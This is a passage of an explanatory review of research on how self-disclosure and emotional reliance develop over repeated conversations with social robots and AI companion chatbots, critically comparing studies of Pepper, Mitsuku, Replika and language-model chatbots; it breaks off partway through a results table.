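# Repeated and playful conversation with AI: self-disclosure and emotional reliance on AI companions

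## What self-disclosure and emotional reliance are, and how they are measured

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses for friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not its maker designed it for that. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults, a third of whom had turned to AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Most of that third used general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT.

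*Building Long-Term Human–Robot Relationships* (Laban, Kappas and colleagues, 2023) found that people told Pepper, a social robot, more about themselves as the sessions went by. Surveys tend to find that people want social robots, which are physical machines built to converse with people, for tasks more than for company. It is unclear whether either finding applies to chatbots, which have no body and often no voice, or whether people who tell a machine more about themselves come to depend on it.

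### Breadth, depth and reciprocity

Self-disclosure is telling another party facts about oneself or one's opinions, experiences or feelings. Ferland, Qu and Koutstaal (2026), in *Personally speaking*, define it as voluntary, which excludes information revealed by a phone's location sensor.

Social penetration theory, which the psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor proposed in 1973, is the standard account of how disclosure helps a relationship develop. New acquaintances exchange safe facts on a few subjects. As they grow closer, they cover more subjects, which Altman and Taylor called breadth, and more private ones, which they called depth. Breadth usually increases first, because jobs and tastes are easier to mention than painful memories.

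*Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026), which used simulated users to test how chatbots respond to confidences, divides the depth of self-disclosure into four levels: public information, personal preferences, personal meaning and emotional vulnerability. An example of the first level is a remark about sketches for a new device, and an example of the fourth is a confession that the speaker's chest tightens before they send work off because they fear being exposed as a fraud.

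Researchers also distinguish descriptive intimacy, which means revealing facts about one's own life, from evaluative intimacy, which means revealing one's thoughts and feelings, including judgments of people and events. "I was diagnosed with HIV in 2019" is descriptive because it reveals a very private fact but states no feeling about it. Kian, Zong and colleagues (2025) adopt these definitions in *Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises*. They regard evaluative intimacy as more important to a therapeutic relationship because it shows what the facts mean to the person.

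Disclosure between humans is reciprocal. Ferland and colleagues adopt a strict definition of reciprocity, in which one partner answers a disclosure with another of equal intimacy. People adjust to each other during the exchange, and liking and disclosure reinforce each other. Laban (2023) explains in *Social Robots as Communication Partners to Support Emotional Well-Being* that when one side reveals far more or less than the other expects, the exchange can feel invasive and damage the relationship.

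A machine has no childhood or marriage to talk about in return, although a chatbot can invent them. Laban suggests that this lack of reciprocity might limit how much people tell a robot and how deeply they disclose. But reciprocity may not be essential. Ferland and colleagues recorded people over several sessions with a daily-planner assistant that was operated by a hidden person and showed very little social behavior. The users still disclosed personal information fairly often.

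### What repetition should do

There are decent reasons to expect disclosure to rise with repeated conversation and decent reasons to expect it to fall.

One reason to expect disclosure to rise with repeated conversation is the mere exposure effect. The psychologist Robert Zajonc showed that people come to like a neutral thing more just by encountering it again. *Stimulus Threat and Exposure Context Modulate the Effect of Mere Exposure* gives two explanations: people learn through repetition that the thing is harmless, and a familiar thing takes less effort to process, which is itself pleasant. By the fifth conversation, a user knows that nothing bad came of the first four. If familiarity also brings liking and trust, social penetration theory predicts that the user will disclose more.

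The novelty effect works against this. People are very interested at first because the thing is new, and their interest then fades. With social robots, the effect may wear off after the first few interactions, according to *An extended framework for characterizing social robots* (2019). Disappointment can reduce interest further. Laban argues that science fiction and a humanlike body lead people to expect a capable conversationalist, and that they withdraw when the robot is not one. In earlier studies reviewed in *Feeding the Coffee Habit* (2023), people interacted less with the toy robot Pleo once it fell short of their first expectations, and children lost interest in a robot called QRIO. By the end of the QRIO study, though, the children were interacting with the robot less often but more warmly, hugging it and pulling its hand to take it for a walk.

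The two predictions may describe different parts of one curve. Under a two-factor model, which *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings* applies to paintings, exposure first raises liking, as the viewer learns that the thing is harmless, and then lowers it through boredom. Simple things bore people sooner. If the model also applies to conversation, a three-session study and a thirty-session study could correctly report opposite trends, and people should tire of a scripted chatbot sooner than of one that can talk about anything. *Persistence of the uncanny valley* adds that strong first reactions, good or bad, tend to weaken with repetition, so liking can drop further in a person who starts out charmed than in one who starts out indifferent.

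All of this is theory about liking. Showing that liking leads to disclosure requires separate evidence from studies that follow the same people over time. *RoboCafé in the Open* (2026) points out that most studies of robots in public places record isolated encounters or pool different users together, and such data cannot show whether any one person opened up or lost interest.

### Why anyone would confide in a machine

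People treat machines socially even when the machines give few social cues. Ferland and colleagues summarise many experiments on "computers as social actors", in which people were polite to computers and treated different computers as different social presences. Language, whether spoken or typed, and back-and-forth interaction over time are among the strongest triggers. The response is largely automatic and does not require believing that the machine has a mind.

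A machine may also feel safer to talk to than a person. Laban describes an experiment in which Lucas and colleagues (2014) had 239 people talk about their mental health with an on-screen interviewer. The experimenters told some that a computer controlled the interviewer and others that a human did. Those who thought it was a computer reported less fear of disclosing and showed their sadness more intensely, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose. In another study that Laban cites, 203 students tended to prefer an artificial interviewer as the topics grew more sensitive because, they said, it could not judge them.

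So the listener has to seem human enough to be worth confiding in, but machine-like enough to feel safe. Giving it a body may upset that balance. Bartneck and colleagues (2010), also in Laban's review, asked 44 students to undress and give details such as their weight in a medical setting. The students were less embarrassed in front of a plain technical box than in front of a robot with a cat's face. The safety is partly an impression, since a company may store what people tell its chatbot. In *Alter egos alter engagement*, You, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) note that uncertainty about how disclosures are stored and who can access them can hold people back.

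### Four measures of disclosure

Studies that report "more self-disclosure" may have measured different things. The simplest measure is quantity, in words or seconds of speech, which a computer can count objectively. Laban notes that longer answers tend to go with greater disclosure. Altman and Taylor used "breadth" to mean the range of subjects. *Better Data from AI Users* describes a usage in which it means an amount measured in words or time, so a paper that reports greater breadth may only have counted words.

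Measuring self-disclosure by word count can give different results from rating its intimacy. Suppose one user types, "I got up at seven, had toast, took the bus because my bike has a flat tyre, and spent most of the day at work sorting invoices" (27 words), and another types, "I'm ashamed of how I treated my brother" (8 words). By word count, the first user disclosed more than three times as much, but anyone rating intimacy would score the second far higher. Real data can show a similar split. In a small study of 22 people that Laban co-wrote, participants said more to an artificial agent when the researchers introduced it as a human, but used more emotional language when they introduced it as a machine.

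Researchers usually measure the depth of self-disclosure by coding transcripts. Kian and colleagues trained four students for two weeks to mark each turn as high or low in descriptive intimacy, and separately in evaluative intimacy. A session's score was the percentage of turns marked high. The coders agreed about 82% of the time overall, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, averaged 0.60. That is respectable, but the remaining disagreement adds real noise to a study with few participants. Because the score is a percentage, it also rises when someone makes less small talk, even if they disclose nothing new.

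Coders can judge only what is written, which is a particular problem with playful chatbots. You et al. asked some of their 96 student participants to answer a wellbeing chatbot in the persona of a friend or relative. Those students wrote more, and more deeply, than students who answered as themselves, so their transcripts show greater "disclosure" although much of it was about somebody else. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li et al. (2026) had the same problem with conversations donated by users of the companion apps Replika and Character.AI, and discarded 41 transcripts that consisted of story role-play.

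The third way to measure self-disclosure is to ask people how much they disclosed. Such questionnaires dominated the field for decades, and Kreiner and Levi-Belz (2019) complain in *Self-Disclosure Here and Now* that few studies looked at what people revealed in conversation. Memory and self-image can distort the answers. But Laban found that people's own ratings matched recordings of their speech fairly well, so self-ratings are still useful.

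The fourth is comfort, which is the easiest to mistake for disclosure itself. Kirk and colleagues use "self-disclosure" to mean how comfortable people felt sharing personal information with the AI, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 68, and it was high in every condition of their trial, including those in which people had talked about government policy and presumably had little occasion to share anything personal. Comfort is closer to willingness to disclose than to actual disclosure.

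### Emotional reliance and its neighbours

Emotional reliance is turning to an AI for comfort or support in a way that makes its absence distressing or displaces other sources of support. Nguyen and colleagues use a broader definition, which counts any turning to an AI for emotional support as reliance. They stress that reliance need not be a problem, since a person can rely heavily on a chatbot without being harmed. They reserve the word "overreliance" for reliance that becomes compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's autonomy.

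Frequency of use is a poor measure of self-disclosure or emotional reliance. A person may talk to a chatbot for hours because it is useful, then stop without missing it. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) reports that young adults' accounts of their own behaviour did not fit definitions of dependence based on time spent.

Attachment, an emotional bond with the AI, is different from both self-disclosure and reliance. Someone can be fond of a companion and still turn to a sister in a crisis, and sharing something intimate with an AI doesn't prove attachment to it. Under the coding rules in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot conversations, a user who describes trauma or a failing marriage counts as attached only if the conversation also contains relationship language or signs of emotional dependence on the AI's responses. This rule is a good safeguard, because a study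 that counted intimate disclosure as a sign of reliance would find the two correlated simply because of how it measured them.

Problematic use is about control. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, define it as use that a person finds hard to regulate and that interferes with the rest of life. The idea descends from research on gambling, gaming and other behavioural addictions, and *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) lists the six signs that researchers there usually look for:

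- salience (the activity dominates a person's thoughts)
- mood modification
- tolerance (a need for more to get the same effect)
- withdrawal symptoms
- conflict
- relapse

Problematic use and emotional reliance both include withdrawal, and the questionnaires that measure them overlap too. Suh and colleagues dropped two items from their problematic-use scale, one on anxiety without access and one on failed attempts to cut down, because a dependence scale in the same survey already had similar items.

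Research on AI as an adviser uses "reliance" in another sense, to mean accepting a system's recommendations, and "overreliance" to mean accepting them when they are wrong. The reliance score of Kirk and colleagues mixes this sense with the emotional one. It covers both wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and acting on its advice or using its information, so it could in principle rise because people had received good advice. Their measure of separation distress, the sadness people felt each week when the conversations ended, is closer to emotional reliance.

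Kirk and colleagues also borrow a distinction from the psychology of motivation between liking an experience and wanting more of it. People usually want more of what they like, but they can also want something without liking it, as in addiction. The novelty effect mainly concerns liking, so a companion could grow dull to a user who still finds it hard to give up.

### How disclosure and reliance could be connected

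Disclosure might produce reliance, because putting a feeling into words can make it less intense, and people go back to what relieves them. Laban cites an experiment by Pauw and colleagues (2022) in which 115 people shared emotional experiences with an artificial agent. Afterwards they felt better, felt closer to the agent and wanted to talk to it again. A companion that remembers what a user has confided may also become harder to replace, since the user would have to tell a new listener everything again.

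The influence could equally run the other way, with reliance increasing disclosure. Someone who already turns to a chatbot whenever they have a bad evening will disclose intimate things while talking about it, and will disclose even more to it if they have stopped confiding in friends.

A third factor, most obviously loneliness, could also drive both disclosure and reliance. In a survey of 138 people during the COVID-19 pandemic, cited by Laban, lonelier respondents were more willing to disclose to a robot. Suh and colleagues cite research linking social anxiety to problematic chatbot use through loneliness and rumination. They also describe a possible loop in which people turn to a companion because they are lonely, and continued use leaves them more isolated. A correlation between disclosure and reliance is consistent with all of these explanations.

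The topic of conversation can also be a common cause of disclosure and reliance. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to discuss either personal and emotional matters or British policy with an AI, and the first group scored higher on both comfort with disclosing and reliance. Random assignment made the groups alike, so loneliness cannot explain the gap. But the emotional topic also changed the AI's replies and what people could rely on it for, and either change might have raised reliance even if disclosure had no effect. A cleaner test would hold the topic fixed and vary only how much people reveal.

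## Experiments with robots over repeated conversations

The finding that people tell a robot more over repeated conversations comes mainly from one experiment by Laban and colleagues. They recruited 40 British adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 39 finished. Almost none had interacted with a robot before. Each participant talked twice a week for five weeks to Pepper, a humanoid robot with moving arms, a rigid face and a high, cheerful voice.

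### Ten conversations with Pepper

Each conversation took five to ten minutes. Pepper greeted the participant, asked how their day or weekend had been, and then asked two questions on that session's topic. The ten topics included work, money, relationships and mental health, and each participant got them in a random order. The random order is a strength of the design. If the questions had become more personal over the weeks, that alone might have made people talk for longer.

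The researchers also randomly split the participants into two groups. One group heard general questions, while the other heard the same questions framed around the COVID-19 pandemic. For example, a question about social life became one about socialising during the pandemic. The pandemic was then at its peak, and the researchers intended this framing to make the conversation more emotional.

An experimenter whom the participants could not see chose Pepper's replies by pressing keys. The replies were prepared in advance and included "I understand" and "I am sorry to hear that". Participants learned about this only after the study.

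Software counted the words and seconds in 1,160 answers, and after every session the participants rated how much they had disclosed. To estimate the trend, Laban and colleagues fitted a straight line to the answers while letting each participant start from their own level. For the group with general questions, the line for length is:

predicted words per answer = 40.78 + 4.97 × session number

This gives about 46 words in the first session and about 90 in the tenth. Answers also got about 2.1 seconds longer each session, rising from roughly 20 seconds to 39, so people spoke at the same pace but for longer. The increase in words was steeper, at about 6 per session, when the researchers left out the opening question about the day or weekend, so small talk does not explain the growth.

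The framing made no detectable difference to the length of people's answers. But each group had only about 20 people, so the estimate is very imprecise. The pandemic group's answers could have started out anywhere from 25 words shorter to 43 words longer.

Self-rated disclosure rose by 0.07 per session, from about 3.4 to 4.0 on a seven-point scale, while the word count doubled. These units are not comparable, but both increases can be measured against how much participants differed from one another. From the first session to the last, the rise was roughly similar for both, at about 0.9 standard deviations for words and 0.7 for self-ratings. The average participant still ended near the middle of the scale, which runs from "not at all" to "to a great extent".

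Session number and framing together explain only about 4% of the variance in answer length. Adding stable differences between participants raises this to about 50%, and the rest is variation among answers by the same person. The average answer can double in length while session number and framing explain so little of the variance because people differ so much in how talkative they are. The standard deviation between participants was 49 words, more than the whole average gain over ten sessions, so a fairly talkative participant said about as much in the first session as the average participant said in the last.

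The model also assumes that everyone's answers grew at the same rate. If some participants' answers grew a lot and others' did not grow at all, the average increase is less certain than the reported range of 3.5 to 6.5 words per session. A straight line also cannot show whether the growth was levelling off by the fifth week, as it might if participants were getting bored.

Participants also rated Pepper as slightly friendlier over time, and as more capable of planning and feeling. Their ratings of how comforting its replies were rose by 0.07 points per session on a seven-point scale. The replies came from the same fixed set throughout, so the change was probably in how participants perceived them.

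Their mood was about half a point higher after a conversation than before it, on another seven-point scale, and it rose by 0.03 points per session. Loneliness fell by 0.05 points per session, or about half a point over the study. All but one of the participants lived with somebody else, and the average loneliness score was 2.9 out of 7, so they were not especially lonely to begin with.

The pandemic group reported more loneliness and stress than the other group, which Laban and colleagues take as a sign that a robot can evoke feelings by raising emotional subjects. The evidence is weak because the difference in loneliness was statistically significant only when the researchers left out the questionnaire from before the first conversation, and the analysis of stress included no measurement from before the conversations.

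### Other explanations for the rise

Every participant in the study talked only to Pepper. They may have got better at answering such questions, or more at ease with the video calls. A person, a chatbot or even a voice recorder might have produced the same growth by asking the same questions. Laban and colleagues acknowledge the lack of a control group, but point out that each participant served as their own control. That comparison can show that participants changed, but not that Pepper caused the change.

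The mood and loneliness results have the same gap. Talking about oneself for a few minutes might improve anyone's mood, whoever is listening, and during a pandemic people can become more or less lonely over five weeks for reasons unrelated to the robot.

Participants received £3 per session and a £20 bonus if they completed all ten. These payments could well explain why people kept coming back, but they are a poor explanation for the growth in words, because the fee was flat and longer answers earned nothing extra. People who get bored with a robot usually stop using it, but these participants had appointments, reminders and a bonus for staying. The study measured how much people said in the sessions they attended, so we don't know whether they would have attended without being paid.

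Participants also saw Pepper only over Zoom. Laban and colleagues suggest that having a body may be why Pepper held people's interest when earlier chatbots had not, and they cite experiments in which people reacted similarly to robots on video and in person. But the study does not show an effect of physical presence, because it did not compare Pepper on video with Pepper in person or with a program without a body. If anything, it is evidence that disclosure can grow without a robot in the room.

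### The caregiver studies

The same team repeated the experiment with informal caregivers, who look after an ill, disabled or elderly friend or relative without pay. Caregivers often hide their worries from the person they care for, and many have few chances to talk about themselves. Laban, Morrison and colleagues described disclosure rising over time in a preliminary report, *Informal caregivers disclose increasingly more to a social robot over time* (2022), and published the full results in *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* (2025).

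Of the 40 caregivers recruited, two never started and four dropped out, mostly because of their caring duties. The remaining 34 all answered the general questions, again over Zoom and again with a hidden operator. The trend was much the same as before, and a little steeper. The predicted values for the first and tenth sessions are:

| Measure | Original sample, general questions | Caregivers |
|---|---|---|
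| Words per answer | 46 to 90 | 52 to 111 |
| Seconds per answer | 20 to 39 | 20 to 45 |
| Self-rated disclosure (1 to 7) | 3.40 to 4.03 | 3.20 to 3.65 |

The benefits to wellbeing were less consistent. Caregivers' mood rose by about a quarter of a point after a conversation, but did not improve from one session to the next. Loneliness fell by 0.05 points per session, as in the first study. Stress was lower at the fifth and tenth sessions than at the start, but did not differ significantly between the fifth and tenth. Caregivers felt just as burdened by their caring duties at the end as at the beginning.

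Caregivers also reported accepting their situation more, seeing it more positively and blaming other people less. The researchers tested nine ways of coping, and these three results only just passed the usual threshold for significance, with p-values of 0.024, 0.045 and 0.047. None would remain significant after a standard correction for running nine tests.

An online atlas of replications lists the caregiver study as the only replication of Laban and colleagues' Pepper study and marks it as successful. That is fair insofar as the result held up in a new group of people with harder lives. But the two studies shared the same researchers, robot, script and video link, so any flaw in the procedure would have carried over. A replication by an unconnected laboratory would be much stronger evidence.

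Laban and colleagues acknowledge that they counted words without analysing what the caregivers said, so they cannot tell whether the caregivers talked about caring at all. They also accept that five weeks may fall within an extended novelty period, but think this unlikely because novelty should have produced a burst of interest at the start rather than a gradual increase. This is a reasonable argument against novelty as the cause of the rise, but it does not rule out practice, which would also produce a gradual increase.

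They also caution that a caregiver with a robot always at hand might rely on it too much, growing attached to it and neglecting their own ways of managing their emotions. To guard against this, they suggest putting such robots in supervised public settings before private homes. Neither Pepper study measured reliance, so we don't know whether the participants who opened up most would also have missed the robot most.

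### Who says the most, and about what

In *Opening Up to Social Robots*, Laban, Kappas and colleagues (2023) reanalyzed the 1,160 answers from the first study to see which emotional states went with longer answers. People who found Pepper's replies comforting said more (a correlation of 0.30 with word count), as did lonelier people (0.22), people in a worse mood (0.17) and introverts (0.11). Stressed people gave slightly longer answers overall, but slightly shorter ones when the researchers held the other factors constant. They suggest this reversal may be noise or a result of overlap between stress and the other factors.

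The analysis treats the 1,160 answers as independent, but they come from only 39 people. For example, there are only 39 introversion scores, however many answers each person gave. All of these associations are therefore less certain than their very small p-values suggest.

The analysis also left out session number, which matters a lot for the result on comfort. Comfort ratings and answer length both rose over the five weeks, so they would correlate to some extent even if neither affected the other. Loneliness, however, fell while answers got longer. Its correlation with answer length therefore probably arises because lonelier participants talked more throughout, not because people opened up as they became lonelier. That would fit the idea that loneliness drives both disclosure and reliance.

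Other papers use the same recordings. In *A Multimodal Neural Network for Recognizing Subjective Self-Disclosure Towards Social Robots*, Powell, Laban and Cross (2025) trained a program to estimate from participants' faces and voices how much they felt they had disclosed. The program may help engineers, but the paper adds no new participants to the evidence on repeated conversation.

*What People Share With a Robot When Feeling Lonely and Stressed* (Laban, Chiang and Gunes, 2025) studied 21 new participants, all university students, and avoids two weaknesses of the Pepper studies. The students talked in person, in places such as university halls, to a robot called QTrobot. The language model GPT-3.5 generated the robot's side of the conversation. In each of five sessions, the robot asked about two positive experiences and one negative one, and helped the student see them in a new light.

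An algorithm sorted the students' 560 disclosures into six themes by similarity of meaning, and a second language model named each theme. Disclosures about connections with others and memorable experiences came from the loneliest students, who averaged 5.3 out of 7 for loneliness. Those about friendship came next, at 5.0. Students who talked about personal development or academic ambition averaged about 4.5. Laban and colleagues infer that people who talk to a robot about friendship may be expressing a lack of it. This is plausible, and it is a reason not to assume that a user who talks cheerfully about friends is doing well. However, the robot's questions partly determined what the students talked about, and the researchers did not correct for the many comparisons they made between themes.

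The study also reports that loneliness fell by 0.15 points per session and stress by 0.06, but these figures deserve little weight. The 21 students filled in the questionnaires only after the first and last sessions, which gives at most 42 scores for each measure. Yet the statistical analysis used 753 observations, which suggests that the same scores were counted many times, making the result look far more certain than it is. The study had no control group. It did not test whether the students disclosed more as the sessions went on, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the Pepper result.

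### Studies in which engagement fell

Most of the older evidence suggests the opposite. Laban and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that long-term studies have often found people engaging less with robots over time. Even owners of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, which is barely social, were excited at first and used it less as they got to know it.

More recent evidence from family homes looks similar. *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026) describes a robot that led activities for parents and children. In a usage record that the paper presents as fairly typical, use generally fell as the novelty wore off. Use of the core activities held up better than use of extras such as jokes and dances. Many of the children found the core activities valuable and expected to keep using them. This small piece of evidence suggests that playful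 features can attract people to a robot without getting them to keep using it.

The decline is not always permanent. In *Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes*, de Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk (2016) placed 70 robots with users for up to six months, and people's opinions of the robot fell at first and later rose. The researchers attribute the recovery to mere exposure, but it could also partly reflect dropout, if the people who disliked the robot gave up on it and stopped answering questions. Some households did give up, and *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?*, by the same three researchers, examines the reasons people gave for refusing or abandoning a robot during a six-month trial in 70 homes.

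If opinions usually dip before they recover, the five-week Pepper study could have ended before a later fall in interest, and a short home study could end after the fall but before the recovery.

The home studies mostly recorded whether people chose to use a robot and what they thought of it, while the Pepper studies recorded how much people said in conversations they had agreed to have. The two sets of results do not strictly conflict, because someone might talk to a robot less and less often and still say more each time.

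The format of Pepper's sessions may also have kept participants from getting bored. Its replies were repetitive, but it raised a new topic in every session, and participants supplied nearly all of the content by talking about their own lives. A robot that tells jokes, by contrast, has to keep finding new ones. Language models may make this easier, and *RoboCafé in the Open* points out that much of the research on long-term use of robots predates them. In one encouraging study, Kian and colleagues found that people doing therapy exercises with a robot run by a language model gave a growing share of engaged responses over time.

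For robots, the claim that "disclosure rises with exposure" is fairly well supported if disclosure means how much people say, and if they have agreed to a fixed series of short interviews, but the evidence comes from only 73 people and a single research team. The evidence that people's disclosures to Pepper became more intimate is much weaker, because it consists of a small rise in their own ratings, and nobody coded the transcripts for depth. It is unclear whether the robot itself caused the increase. An experiment could largely settle this by having some participants answer the same ten sets of questions from a plain recorded voice, and by letting everyone stop whenever they liked without losing money.

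## Studies of chatbots over repeated conversations

The chatbot study most similar to the Pepper experiment found almost the opposite. Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis asked 118 people to have seven conversations with the chatbot Mitsuku over three weeks. After each one, participants filled in a questionnaire on topics such as self-disclosure, intimacy and how attractive they found Mitsuku as company. Their ratings fell as the study went on, and they reported little feeling of friendship.

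### Mitsuku and Replika

Mitsuku, now called Kuki, has the persona of an 18-year-old woman from Leeds. It had won the Loebner Prize, an annual award for the most humanlike program, five times, so it was a strong chatbot for its time, but social chatbots then mostly followed scripts and usually could not refer back to earlier conversations. The participants were mostly students, according to Tilburg University, where Croes and Antheunis work. They chatted with Mitsuku for at least five minutes every three days, after a reminder. Croes and Antheunis attributed the decline partly to the novelty wearing off, because Mitsuku became predictable and less enjoyable after the first conversation.

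The transcripts look different from the ratings. *I Am in Your Computer While We Talk to Each Other* (2022) analyzes all 420 conversations of 60 randomly chosen participants. Participants revealed something about themselves in about a quarter of their utterances, and this share did not change significantly over the seven conversations. Mitsuku's disclosures fell from 28% of its utterances to 20%. So the participants may have lost interest in Mitsuku without becoming more guarded.

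The analysis could have missed a change in how much people disclosed, though, because it measured disclosure as a share of each conversation. Someone who typed half as much in the last conversation as in the first could get the same score for both. The Pepper studies counted words, so the flat trend for Mitsuku and the rising trend for Pepper are based on different measures.

Participants also disclosed more in conversations in which Mitsuku asked more questions, partly because an answer to a personal question counts as a disclosure. Mitsuku asked questions at a steady rate throughout, which may be why disclosure held up while enjoyment fell. Pepper's sessions also consisted of questions, and people may keep answering even when they are bored with the chatbot or robot asking. However, *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026) reports that participants sometimes felt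 pushed when a chatbot persistently asked for more about their feelings. In that month-long study, 22 adults chatted with a language-model companion called Day.

Marita Skjuve and colleagues found a more favourable pattern among users of the companion app Replika. In one study, they interviewed 25 people over 12 weeks. The relationships formed gradually and mostly as social penetration theory predicts, in that people disclosed more personal things as they grew closer to Replika. Users varied a lot in how soon they began to confide.

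In another 12-week study, Skjuve and colleagues sent questionnaires to 28 people every two weeks. The conversations covered everything from emotional problems to everyday activities, but the range could narrow as the relationship matured. A researcher who only counted topics might therefore conclude that a user was withdrawing when the conversations were getting deeper. Some users also experienced talk about their day, or play and fantasy, as intimate, which someone coding the transcript would probably miss. Skjuve and colleagues identified at least four ways depth could develop, depending on rewards such as self-reflection and drawbacks such as technical faults.

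Two differences between the Mitsuku and Replika studies could explain their opposite results. Replika was better at conversation, and its users had chosen it, while Croes and Antheunis assigned Mitsuku to people who had not sought out a chatbot. People who found Replika dull could delete it and would be unlikely to volunteer for 12 weeks of interviews about it.

The way researchers summarise their data may also matter. *Can We Be Friends with GPT?* (2024), a thesis based on 11 case studies, notes the same contradiction between group results from laboratories and studies of individuals in natural settings, and argues that conventional analyses describe friendship poorly. An average could fall even if a few people became very fond of Mitsuku.

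### Five days of conversations about relationships

To tell whether the chatbot or the kind of people who choose to use it matters more, researchers need to give a capable chatbot to people who did not seek it out. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, did this by recruiting people through Prolific and asking them to have a typed conversation about their personal relationships with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five consecutive days. The final sample was 992 people. About 10% of those who completed the first session dropped out before the end, at similar rates in every group.

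The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions of the chatbot:

- a control version, which kept no information from one day to the next
- a memory version, which received a running summary of the participant's earlier conversations
- a survey version, which received a profile based on a long questionnaire that every participant had filled in beforehand, covering matters such as personality, health, values and hobbies

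After each conversation, participants rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that it had been "intimate or deep". The rating rose by 0.11 points per session in the control group, or 0.44 points from the first day to the fifth, and the other groups did not differ significantly.

Akbulut and colleagues report the effect as d = 0.12 per session. They divide the change by only the variation that remains after accounting for stable differences between people, which gives a larger d than dividing by all the variation would. Participants' typical ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, and the whole five-day rise was a little over a third of that.

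The trend also varied widely between participants, with a standard deviation of about 0.17 points per session, which is larger than the average trend. If the individual trends follow a bell curve, roughly a quarter of participants found their conversations less deep as the days went by.

The researchers also used another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to count disclosures in the transcripts. It split each message into single statements and counted those that expressed the participant's feelings, opinions, experiences or personal facts. The counts rose in all three groups, and fastest in the memory group. The published estimates imply an increase over the five days of just over a fifth in the control group and just over a third in the memory group.

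The memory version had nothing to remember on the first day, so faster growth afterwards fits the idea that remembering encourages people to say more. The evidence is not strong, though, because the difference in growth came from an exploratory analysis that did not correct for multiple tests (p = 0.011), and the difference in average counts narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052).

Like word counts, these counts are a poor measure of intimacy. Under the coding instructions, "That movie is terrible" is a disclosure because it expresses an opinion, and opinions were the most common type. Writing longer messages would also tend to raise a participant's count. This may be why people in the memory group disclosed more but didn't rate their conversations as deeper. Their answers were also similar to the control group's on a final questionnaire about which private matters they had discussed, such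 as their deepest feelings and things they felt guilty about.

Participants also came to feel closer to the chatbot. They chose one of seven pictures to show how close they felt, and their choices rose by 0.15 steps per session and averaged a little over 4 across the study. By the end, their rating of how acceptable it is for people to share intimate information with AI had risen by 0.74 points, compared with 0.47 for having friendships with AI and 0.17 for seeking its advice. Memory and the survey profile had no detectable effect on closeness or on the acceptability of sharing intimate information.

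None of this measures emotional reliance. Akbulut and colleagues tested "over-reliance", by which they meant accepting bad suggestions. They asked participants to list uses for a paperclip and offered them AI suggestions, half of which were impossible, such as extending a wifi signal. The three groups accepted similar numbers of impossible suggestions.

The results on advice bear more directly on whether AI displaces other sources of support. After the study, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot about personal issues than asking an acquaintance, a friend or an expert such as a therapist. Comfort with asking people had fallen since the start in the control and memory groups, but in the survey group, comfort with asking friends and experts held steady. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot with a ready-made file on the user seems more obviously a machine, and so a less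 natural substitute for a person. That explanation is a guess, and a drop in comfort over five days does not show that participants stopped confiding in friends.

### Could the order of topics explain the rise?

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure drove most of the changes. The trouble is that the topics changed along with the number of conversations. They were:

1. the qualities of a healthy relationship, as a blueprint for a future one
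2. how the participant gives and receives appreciation or affection
3. the participant's boundaries with a particular person, perhaps someone who drains their energy
4. a past occasion when somebody hurt or wronged them
5. a difficult conversation that they need to have with someone

A person can discuss the first topic in generalities, but the fourth calls for a specific painful memory and the fifth for current fears about a real relationship. The paper lists the topics in this order and reports no shuffling, whereas Laban and colleagues randomized the order for each of Pepper's participants. Even people new to the chatbot might well rate a conversation on the fourth topic as deeper than a conversation on the first.

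In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the topic had this kind of effect on how comfortable people were disclosing. The DeepMind topics differ less from each other than the emotional and political topics in that trial, but the increase to be explained is also small. The order of the topics could also have raised the disclosure counts, since a story about an old quarrel contains more personal experiences and feelings than a list of ideals.

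The rise in closeness is harder to attribute to the topics, though sharing a painful experience could have produced some of it. Ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness also rose steadily, which suggests that people were warming to it in general. The topics cannot explain why disclosures grew faster with memory, because all three groups discussed the same ones. The memory result is therefore better evidence of cause and effect than the overall rise, although it is statistically weaker.

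Shuffling the order of the topics would have largely resolved this question. Like the Pepper studies, this one had no group without AI, such as people writing about their relationships in a private diary. We can therefore tell from it which kind of chatbot had more effect, but not how much effect talking to a chatbot had. People might have come to find intimate conversations with AI more acceptable simply because they had just been paid to have five of them.

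### A new chatbot for people who already have a companion

Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, surveyed 303 American users of Replika or Character.AI about their companions. Then 110 of them had one conversation a week for four weeks with "Study Bot", a plain chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Its instructions were little more than to act as an AI companion, listen and keep its answers short. From the second week on, it had access to each person's earlier conversations.

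Participants rated Study Bot every week on 22 measures that they had already used to rate their own companions. The averages for five of them were:

| Rating (1 to 7) | Own companion | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of disclosure | 4.66 | 3.81 | 3.73 | 4.00 | 4.17 |
| Amount of disclosure | 4.73 | 4.41 | 4.24 | 4.33 | 4.53 |
| Engagement | 4.43 | 4.25 | 3.86 | 3.97 | 4.24 |
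| Attachment | 4.84 | 4.63 | 4.17 | 4.54 | 4.65 |
| Withdrawal | 3.50 | 2.92 | 2.93 | 2.92 | 2.94 |

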